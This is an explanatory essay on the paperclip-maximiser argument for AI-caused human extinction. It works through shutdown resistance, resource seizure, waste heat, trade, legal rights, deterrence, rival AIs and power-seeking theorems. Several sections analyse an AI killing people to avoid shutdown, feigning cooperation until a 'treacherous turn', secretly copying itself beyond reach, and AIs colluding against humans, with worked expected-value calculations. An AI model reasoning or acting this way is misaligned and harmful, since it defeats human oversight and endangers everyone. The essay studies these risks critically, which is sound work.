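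Some processes also take the same amount of time however fast a mind thinks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Anthropic's example of finding out what a drug does over decades of use. A paperclip maximiser would similarly have to wait for furnaces to heat up and for ships to arrive with ore.

Until robots could mine, build and repair everything its computers depend on, a paperclip maximiser would need people to do those jobs, whatever it planned to do later. Robots could eventually take over this work, and the maximiser would have good reason to build them.

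## Why would human survival get in the way of making paperclips?

Once robots could do all the work that its computers and factories depend on, a paperclip maximiser would no longer need people. That alone wouldn't give it a reason to kill them, just as not needing sparrows wouldn't give it a reason to kill sparrows. The argument also has to show that keeping people alive would mean fewer paperclips, or that making paperclips would kill them. This could happen in three ways.

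| Route to human deaths | Incentive behind it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| People are a threat | Self-preservation | People could still switch the AI off or build a rival, and killing them costs it less than guarding against them |
| People and their habitat are resources | Self-improvement, and the goal of making paperclips | The AI can use what people live on, and gains more by taking it than the taking costs |
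| People are bystanders | Both, indirectly, because both call for more machines and power | The AI's industry grows very large on Earth, and it does nothing to keep the planet liveable |

Bostrom mentions the first two routes in a footnote to his 2012 paper, where he writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

### People as a threat

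The most obvious threat humans pose to the AI is that they could shut it down. An AI with a reason to resist shutdown also has a reason to disarm anyone who might attempt it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people who have built one superintelligence could also build a rival to it. He thinks people alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but the rival might. He also expects killing everyone to be easier than catching every attempt to build a rival.

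Suppose a maximiser expects to make a trillion clips if nobody interferes, and people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping it before it makes any. If it leaves them alone, it loses a billion clips on average. Guarding them means making 100 million fewer clips but cuts the risk to one in 100,000. The remaining risk loses it another 10 million on average, for a total of 110 million. If killing them means making only 50 million fewer clips and is certain to work, the AI kills them. But if the attack has even a one-in-10,000 chance of failing and getting the AI destroyed, the average loss from attacking rises to 150 million, and guarding people becomes the better plan.

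An AI that might well lose a fight has a reason to cooperate, as Shulman argued. But an AI that people can't seriously trouble has little to gain by killing them for safety, as Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but that for a very powerful one the threat would be "a rounding error". The danger of an AI killing people for its own safety is therefore greatest when it can defeat them but can't yet safely ignore them.

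Another participant in that discussion claims that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. This assumes much better hardware than the old V100 chips, on which one human-level mind might use 10 kilowatts, about a hundred times as much as a resting human body. At that rate, one guard for each of 8.3 billion people would use about four times as much energy as the whole world does now. That would be a huge burden for an AI just starting out, but under 2% of the energy used by an industry 260 times the size of today's.

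### People as raw material

Yudkowsky's best-known sentence on the subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Human bodies would be a very poor source of metal, though many people picture machines harvesting them. An adult's body contains about 4 grams of iron, enough for four one-gram paperclips, so the world's 8.3 billion people hold about 33,000 tonnes. Steelmakers produce roughly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, which means they match that amount about every nine minutes.

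Four grams of iron per person is a little high as an average, because many women have less and children have much less. At 2.5 grams each, the total falls to less than six minutes of steel output. Even if the four-gram estimate were ten times too low, the total would equal only an hour and a half of output. People would also be harder to collect than iron ore, because they are spread across the world and would try to get away, while ore lies in large deposits.

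The energy in living things would be more useful to an AI. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. Burning it all would therefore give an AI a one-time boost worth about ten days of sunlight. He argues that even a small head start could matter to an AI trying to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach.

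Soares also points out that an AI doesn't have to choose between the biosphere and richer sources elsewhere, because it can use both. The biosphere is worth using if it yields more energy than it takes to collect. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would eventually take the material for 33 billion clips in our bodies if making those clips used up less than 33 billion clips' worth of resources. It would leave our bodies until near the end, but by then it would probably have taken many things that people can't live without.

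### Land, heat and sunlight

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that we contain "conveniently located atoms" an AI could use, and that we depend on many more resources around us. He argues that the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to shape the future alone, that its goal might be nothing like ours, and that it would probably want resources without limit. From these claims he concludes that humanity's quick extinction could easily follow, but not that it is certain.

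Bostrom defends the third claim by arguing that even a machine with no one to impress could always use more resources for backups, defences or computers to plan with. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to protect it. He accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't gather and use resources efficiently, so the incentive grows as the agent's technology improves.

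Heat is the easiest part of the conflict to calculate. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out what this means for a planet whose energy use keeps growing. Today's waste heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added. In their simple model, waste heat multiplies the planet's surface temperature, measured from absolute zero, by

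(1 + *H*/*A*)^(1/4),

where *H* is the waste heat and *A* is the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, provide the other figures. The world uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). About 5,474,000 exajoules of sunlight reach Earth, which absorbs 70% of them, or 3,832,000. That is 6,053 times as much as the world's energy use. If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, waste heat will equal absorbed sunlight after

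ln(6,053) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

At 10% a year, this takes 91 years. At one doubling a year, it takes less than 13.

| Average warming from waste heat alone | Energy use compared with today | Years at 10% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 260 times | 58 | 8.0 |
| 10 °C | 890 times | 71 | 9.8 |
| 54 °C (waste heat equals absorbed sunlight) | 6,050 times | 91 | 12.6 |

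The last row means an average surface temperature of nearly 70 °C, and harvests would fail long before that. The model also leaves out the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would trap more heat. An AI would want to keep the planet cool enough for its own equipment, but it could build machines that work at temperatures no crop can survive.

Both growth rates are far above the historical one. World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate it would take about 400 years to reach the level in the last row. Growth close to yearly doubling would require what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes as an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. The paper predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots. Nobody knows whether energy use could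 ever double every year, but a lack of fuel might not prevent it. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans hold enough deuterium, a fuel for nuclear fusion, to supply the energy use in the last row for about four million years, though this would require fusion power that works on a huge scale.

An AI could avoid most of this heat by running on sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly black solar panel adds only 30% as much heat as the energy it absorbs. But solar panels take up land. If half the sunlight that reaches Earth gets through to the ground, and panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 250 times today's energy use. An industry growing at 10% a year would need that much after 58 years, and one that doubled every year would need it after eight. So if the AI put no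 panels at sea, people would have lost all their farmland by about the time that waste heat from fusion would have warmed the planet by 3 °C.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story in which people lose their farmland without anyone meaning to kill them. Robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. In more and more places, solar panels earn more money than crops, and in some regions, pollution that is harmless to machines poisons people. Humans protest, but they have little money and few votes, and most of those still alive starve within a few years after the world gives up farming. The story is offered as a possibility rather than a prediction, and it doesn't require a paperclip maximiser or any single AI in charge. The routes to human deaths still overlap here, because when some people turn to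 violence, the machines kill them as pests.

An AI could also move its industry off the planet. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests putting energy-intensive work such as AI data centres in space, where radiators can release heat directly. That would protect Earth from the heat, but industry in space could eventually block our sunlight. Soares expects a superintelligence to surround the Sun with collectors, or take it apart, after which Earth would freeze even if the AI never harmed anyone directly. Energy use would have to double 44 times from today's level to match the Sun's whole output. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for it would lose very little energy.

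Christiano thinks damage from rapid industrial growth is both more important and more plausible than the loss of the Sun. He suggests that an AI might not slow down to prevent this damage if it were at war with an equally powerful AI, because growing a few days sooner could decide which of them gets most of the resources. If one AI were in charge of the world, those few days would make almost no difference to the total resources it would ever have. When he wrote, he considered such conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

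### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In the best-known recent version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They start from the fact that developers can't read what a trained system has learned. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, which may not be what its developers intended.

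In their fifth chapter, they argue that such a machine would have no use for us. According to Collier's critical review, *More Was Possible*, the chapter answers five objections: two versions of the hope that the AI might find humans useful, and the suggestions that it might trade with us, keep us as pets, or not care enough to kill us. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, makes two central points in reply to such hopes: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

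A paperclip maximiser might employ people in its factories for a while, but if it could build robots that made more clips from the same resources, it would switch to them. Similarly, if it could take what we have, it would trade with us only if that led to more clips.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the book's long story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and makes itself superintelligent. It then invents microscopic factories that can copy themselves and covers Earth with power plants and solar panels.

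Kraus objects that the people in the story are implausibly careless. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, even though Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He adds that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could be billions of other capable AIs, some of which might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to control those AIs either, and that they might work together against us. Kraus thinks they may be wrong about how hard AIs are to align, and that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

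Collier thinks the book's biggest weakness is that Yudkowsky and Soares have kept the same views while AI has changed. She also complains that their case depends on AI becoming superhuman very suddenly, which they hardly argue for. They say humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. But if AIs became dangerous gradually, some would probably fail in ways that people could survive and learn from. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. Collier disagrees, and she is right that the book's near-certainty depends on one, because gradual progress would give people more chances to correct their mistakes, though they might not take them.

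Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say the book calls today's safety research insufficient, which is a weaker claim than calling it irrelevant. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that the research will still be insufficient after more work, some of it by AIs.

These criticisms are mostly about whether a superintelligence would have a goal that conflicts with ours, and whether it could defeat us. They are much weaker against the claim that an all-powerful machine with no concern for people would use up what they live on. But the book's title is right only if every step holds. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people fail to align a superintelligence, a 90% chance that it then takes over, and a 90% chance that it then leaves no room for us. The chance that all three happen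 is 73%, which is a terrible risk but far less certain than "everyone dies".

### Extinction or loss of control?

Extinction means everybody dies. In a *loss of control*, which researchers also call disempowerment, people may go on living but can no longer decide what happens to them. They might still farm and raise children, but they couldn't switch the AI off or stop it from building on their land.

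The argument is stronger for loss of control than for extinction. A maximiser that can take away people's power to stop it with little effort or risk has a reason to do so, whatever it plans to do next. It has a reason to kill them only if that serves its goal better than keeping them under guard, or if it wants something they need to survive.

Humans could also lose control to AIs that are only about as capable as people. According to Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an online essay, such AIs could come to outnumber us and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but are more divided about whether this would lead to extinction.

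Estimates of these risks vary, and all of them are guesses. In the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. Another participant first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that in such a case it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely after such a takeover. The same participant later lowered the 50% figure to about 20%. MacAskill describes the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example.

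If people lost control to the imaginary paperclip maximiser, they would be much more likely to die out. If leaving people alive reduced its total by even one paperclip, it would not leave them alive. Soares's post is about an AI that doesn't care about us at all, and he says that expecting everyone to die also requires a separate argument that real AIs will be like this. Christiano finds it hard to believe that a mind people created, and that has dealt with them, wouldn't care at all. He thinks it could easily end up caring a little, for better or worse. Even a slight preference for keeping us alive could outweigh the small gain from using our share of the planet.

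Loss of control could also lead to extinction slowly, because a population that had lost its land and income might have fewer and fewer children. Critch and Tsimerman leave falling birth rates out of their taxonomy because they are concerned with people being killed.

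## Would it have reason to spare us, and could we stop it?

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. If the collectors couldn't move aside as Earth orbited, the AI would have to leave a whole ring open, but it would still lose only about one part in 23,000. Many people conclude that it wouldn't bother to take our share.

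In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, one of the world's richest people. Arnault has about $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that is $77. He could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't unless he wants to.

A paperclip maximiser has no reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Suppose it expects to make 10³⁰ clips if it uses all the sunlight. Leaving the gap would mean making about 4.5 × 10²⁰ fewer. Our survival adds nothing to its total, so it would close the gap, even to gain a single clip. If leaving the gap didn't reduce the total, the AI would be indifferent, and we would survive only by luck.

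The size of the Solar System therefore matters much less than whether the AI wants people to live. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power all of us. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI that valued our lives could keep us alive even if it had no other source of energy.

### Would it rather trade with us?

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Economists call the reason *comparative advantage*. Suppose a machine can make either 100 coils of wire or 50 crates in an hour, while a person can make either one coil or two crates. The machine gives up two coils for each crate it makes, while the person gives up only half a coil.

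Suppose a person and the machine swap crates for coils, one for one. The person spends ten hours making 20 crates and trades them for 20 coils, which would have taken the person 20 hours to make. The machine spends 12 minutes making those coils and gets 20 crates that would have taken it 24 minutes. Both save time, even though the machine is 100 times as fast at making coils and 25 times as fast at making crates.

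But the person may still not earn enough to live on. The machine will never pay more than two coils for a crate, since it can make its own at that price, so the person can earn at most four coils an hour. If they need the equivalent of five coils an hour for food and shelter, they will starve. Better machines would make this worse. If the machine learned to make 150 crates an hour, it would pay at most 1.33 coils for an hour of the person's work.

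The machine might also gain more by taking the land that feeds the person. Suppose that land could power equipment that makes ten coils an hour. Even if the person worked for nothing, their two crates would save the machine only four coils. Taking the land would therefore gain it six more coils an hour than keeping the person at work, so it would come out ahead unless it lost more production than that in taking the land.

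Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but feeding them all wasn't worth the cost. Soares adds that people keep most of the remaining horses because they like them. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with us once it can turn the same matter into a better trading partner, or into a drone it doesn't have to pay.

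### Could legal rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using the law to give humans and AIs more to gain from peace. Goldstein is a philosopher, and Salib is the law professor who argued that AIs won't want to improve themselves. They think humans and AIs will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying the other or permanently taking away its power, even though the conflict would do both sides great harm. The invented scores in this table show how that could happen.

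| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | People 5, AI 5 | People 0, AI 8 |
| **People attack** | People 8, AI 0 | People 2, AI 2 |

If people don't attack, the AI scores 8 by attacking and 5 by not attacking. If people attack, it scores 2 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking scores higher in both cases, and people face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had attacked.

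Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. AIs and humans could then make a long series of small deals. Neither side would risk much on any one deal, and a side that cheated would lose all the later ones. Suppose these deals raised each side's score for mutual peace to 10. Neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, but attacking would still be the better response to an attack. The prisoner's dilemma would have become a stag hunt, in which peace lasts only while each side trusts the other.

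They expect much less from a law that only protects AIs from needless harm, as some laws protect animals. Such a law might restrain people, but it would give an AI nothing to lose by attacking them.

The arrangement might not last with a paperclip maximiser. The AI would gain less from trade as robots took over the work it paid people to do, and more from an attack as it grew stronger. If attacking a peaceful humanity came to be worth 12, it would attack. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. But a company can't defeat the courts and police it faces if it breaks a contract, whereas a superintelligence might be able to. Property rights could even speed up a loss of control, because AIs could use them to buy the land that people live on.

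### What if it cared about us a little?

Christiano hopes that a real AI might care about us slightly, which could be enough to spare us because it would have to give up so little. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Human societies give up larger shares for things they barely care about. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and Christiano thinks we would spend far more than that to help aliens, or to respect gods we are fairly sure don't exist.

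In *But why would the AI kill us?* and the discussion below it, Soares replies that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about *something* like humans, but it might then replace us with a version it liked better, which he would still count as killing us. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might end up changing it, for example to stop wild animals suffering. *Niceness is unnatural* makes the related argument that human kindness depends on so many details of how our minds work that a very different mind would probably develop something we wouldn't recognise as kindness.

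Christiano seems right that an AI could come to care about people even if no one has solved alignment. Developers train today's language models on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of concern for other people, and then train them to be helpful. It would be surprising if this had no effect on what such an AI valued. But Soares is right that the effect might not be a wish to keep us alive as we are.

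Whether an AI would spare us also depends on how it weighs its concern for us against everything else it wants. Suppose its utility is the number of clips plus a fixed bonus for each living person. If it expects to make 10³⁰ clips, and sparing us would reduce that total by a billionth, it would lose 10²¹ clips, or about 120 billion for each of the 8.3 billion people alive. An AI that valued a human life at a million clips would therefore kill us all, even though it cared about us. A little concern is enough only if the bonus is very large in clips, or if extra clips matter less to the AI once it has plenty. Christiano's comparison with human societies works partly because people want many different things, and an extra dollar means less to them when they are rich.

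In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates the chance that everyone would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power.

| What kills everyone | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Side effects of industrial growth | 15% |
| The takeover itself, or the AIs' efforts to stay in power afterwards | 5%, if industrial growth doesn't do it |
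| AIs that want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |

He puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. By these estimates, a takeover would on average kill about half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably have some reason to spare us, and the first figure in the table would be much higher if he didn't. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive anyway, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be in a hurry, or in a race with other AIs, or it might never act on such a low priority. An AI with only a slight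 motive might also boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter.

The 85% is a guess, and Greenblatt describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One commenter found his reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

A pure paperclip maximiser would have none of this concern, so it would spare us only if someone rewarded it with the means to make more paperclips than it could by killing us. Greenblatt's estimate includes the possibility of such rewards from others, such as aliens who would like humans to survive. Soares thinks an AI might plausibly store records of our brains to sell to aliens. Christiano suggests that an AI might also behave kindly in case it was living in a simulation run by someone who meant to reward kindness.

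A maximiser would take even a far-fetched possibility like this seriously, because sparing us would lose it so few clips. If it would lose a billionth of its clips by sparing us, but had a one-in-a-million chance of being rewarded with 1% more, its expected gain would be ten times its loss. But it would also have to consider that somebody might reward it for not sparing us. Soares says at least one version of this reasoning has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Nobody knows whether any such benefactors exist, so relying on them would be reckless.

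### Would rival AIs protect us?

A maximiser can do as it likes with Earth only if nobody can stop it, and other AIs might be able to. The lead it would need depends partly on how quickly AIs are improving. If they double in ability every year, an AI that is six months ahead of its closest rival is about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. A fast intelligence explosion would therefore make it much easier for one AI to defeat all the others.

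Soares thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage and end any conflict quickly, and he suspects this belief explains much of his disagreement with Christiano about fights over resources. Another participant in their discussion objects that even a very clever AI would face competition, laws, and shortages of money, energy, materials and private knowledge. He thinks it would be nearly impossible to overcome all of these within hours or days. A third expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than six months, but still puts the probability of several competing groups at up to 80%.

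Rivals could stop a paperclip maximiser from taking everything, but they wouldn't necessarily protect people. A rival AI that wanted only staples would have no more use for us than the paperclip maximiser would. The participant who expects several groups thinks they would probably work together to take power from humans, and compares them to the European colonial powers, which constantly fought one another while conquering other peoples. Others reply that AIs could also make deals with humans, and that cooperation may be just as hard for AIs as it is for us.

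AIs can cooperate without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. But these agents all belonged to one company and were taking the same test. AIs with conflicting goals might find it much harder to trust one another.

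Even one powerful rival AI that wanted people to live would help us a great deal. Suppose it controlled 1% of all resources, and sparing us would take a billionth of all resources from the maximiser. The rival could give the maximiser twice that amount and still keep nearly everything it had. The maximiser would accept because it would end up with more clips, but the rival would need to be able to enforce the deal. Such a deal would be much harder to make during a war between the AIs, when each might need all its resources.

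### Why a weak AI might wait

While a maximiser still needed human industry, killing everyone would end paperclip production. Greenblatt adds that an AI might avoid killing people because it needed human allies for a while. But an AI could take control of a government or a company and still have people do the work, so needing people would give it a reason to keep them alive but not to obey them.

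The AI could also cooperate until it was strong enough to win. Suppose a takeover attempt would have a 20% chance of success today and a 90% chance in five years, but each year there is a 10% chance that its owners replace it or a rival overtakes it. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its chance of success if it waits is 0.59 × 0.9, or 53%. It would make far more clips by winning than by working for people in the meantime, so it waits.

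If the yearly risk were 30%, the AI's chance of lasting five years would be only 17%, and waiting would give it a 15% chance of success overall. It would then do better to act at once, unless cooperating permanently was better still. Replacing AIs often therefore gives each one less time to grow strong, but also a reason to act before it is replaced.

Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is safe, because the AI could be cooperating only until it is strong enough to stop. Bostrom calls the moment it stops the "treacherous turn". A commenter on Soares's post thinks the first AI that tries to wipe us out could be too weak to succeed. A failed attempt could be a valuable warning, but it would probably come from an AI that was impatient or bad at judging its chances, and we might learn little from it about a more patient one.

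### Could we deter it?

People could threaten to shut the AI down if it attacked. Suppose a maximiser would make *V* clips if it won and none if it lost, and that by cooperating it could make a share *s* of *V*. It attacks when its chance of winning, *p*, is high enough that

*p* × *V* > *s* × *V*,

or simply *p* > *s*. If cooperation would give it 1% of what it could get by ruling everything, the threat works only while its chance of winning is below 1%. If people could offer it half, the threat would work until its chance of winning reached 50%. The AI would also have to believe that people would keep their side of the bargain.

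Deterring a paperclip maximiser is hard because its goal has no upper limit, so it could gain an enormous amount by overpowering us. If we offered it a billion clips a year to cooperate, that would be almost nothing compared with what it could make from the whole Solar System. The threat of a shutdown would also deter it much less if it could secretly copy itself to places nobody can reach, because the copies could continue its work.

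People therefore have the best chance of stopping a maximiser while it is still weak and they still control its computers and electricity. They would have to act before they had an obvious reason to, since a patient maximiser would try to avoid giving them one.

### How likely do researchers think extinction is?

In September 2026, AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers, conducted in December 2024. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

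The median has doubled since the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 median for the same question as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean has barely risen since then, so the change was mostly in the middle of the range. The respondents weren't necessarily the same in both years.

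AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and only about 10% replied. It thinks researchers at the most advanced AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers can also depend heavily on the wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. That 56-year gap is a good reason not to treat the 10% estimate as precise.

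People who choose to take part in debates about AI risk often give higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion began. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. His estimate comes from a series of interviews whose makers admit that they didn't choose a representative sample.

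Forecasters have given lower figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Some higher figures in the news are for much smaller disasters. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

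The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent loss of control, so the answers don't show how many researchers expect everyone to die. If there were a 10% chance of an AI takeover, and a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the chance of extinction from a takeover would be 2.5%. Christiano has long doubted that a takeover would kill everyone, but he is worried about how soon one might happen. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

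## Does the reasoning hold for AI systems with other goals?

Nobody plans to build a paperclip maximiser, so the argument matters only if it also applies to goals that real AI systems might have. Bostrom and Omohundro claim it does, because survival, resources and greater ability help with almost any goal. Several researchers have tried to prove that claim mathematically, but some philosophers argue that the theorems show much less than people think.

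The basic idea is a matter of counting. Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down or go on to any one of *n* other futures. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat the value it places on each future as an independent random number. There are *n* + 1 futures in all, and each has the same chance of being the one it values most. The chance that it prefers shutdown is therefore

1 ÷ (*n* + 1).

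An AI that stays on can reach many possible futures, but shutdown leads to only one. If each future is equally likely to be the one the AI's goal ranks highest, the chance that shutdown ranks highest is 50% with one alternative, 10% with nine and 0.1% with 999.

This argument assumes that a goal is as likely to favour one future as another, and that there is a right way to count futures. Critics have disputed both assumptions.

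### Would an AI leave alone what it doesn't care about?

People often hope that an AI with no interest in us would ignore us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tested this hope with a model that divides the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ).

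An agent is *indifferent* to a region if the value it places on that region is the same whatever happens there.

Suppose an AI in a desert wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It has 100 units of energy. Covering the neighbouring farmland with solar panels would use 10 units and yield 50, leaving it with 140. If more energy means more digits, its best plan includes the panels, because its utility function gives no weight to the farmland or the farmers.

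Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns whatever resources it uses a "cheap lunch". They prove that an agent can add a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to without lowering its utility, as long as the plan borrows only resources that would otherwise lie idle. If the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere, the agent has an incentive to acquire them.

An AI may take over a region even if it cares about it. Suppose solar panels on farmland would bring in 40 units of energy. If the AI valued the intact farmland as much as the digits it could calculate with 30 units, it would still take the land. It would leave the farmers alone if it valued the farmland at 50 units. In this model, an agent likewise cooperates through trade only while that brings in more than taking things by force.

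Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do, that it always finds the best plan, and that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. It also assumes that extra resources never do harm, although in practice they can attract rivals and take time to manage. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because it shows that an AI with no reason to hurt us might not leave us alone.

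### What "power" means in the theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems on this question. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The *reward function*, which lists the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now.

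They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V_R(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, V_R(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards, and E averages over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

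Power here means having good options whatever your goal turns out to be, and an agent can have plenty of it without controlling anyone else. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After a shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward for a single state. If it can instead choose which of two states to stay in, it will pick the better one, and its power rises to 2/3. If it can choose from nine, its power is 0.9.

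### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle it, so that the same rewards go to different states, then count how many of the shuffled versions favour one action over another. Their result about "most goals" therefore refers to most of these shuffled versions, not to most of the goals that people might give an AI.

Suppose a robot can go left, which leads to shutdown, or right, where it can settle in either a workshop or a library. The three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, which gives six possible orders. Going left is best in the two orders where shutdown is worth the most, and going right is best in the other four, where either the workshop or the library is worth the most.

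The proof relies on swapping rewards. In any order where shutdown is worth the most, swapping its reward with the workshop's makes going right better. This pairs each order that favours shutdown with its own order that favours going right, so at least as many orders favour going right as favour shutdown, whichever three numbers we start with.

To state the theorems, write *x* ≥most *y* if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions make *x* bigger than *y* as make *y* bigger than *x*. Let F(*s*) be the set of paths open to the agent from state *s*, described by how often each path visits each state. F(*s*) "contains a copy" of F(*s*′) if swapping the labels of some states turns every path in F(*s*′) into one in F(*s*). Slightly simplified, the two main theorems are:

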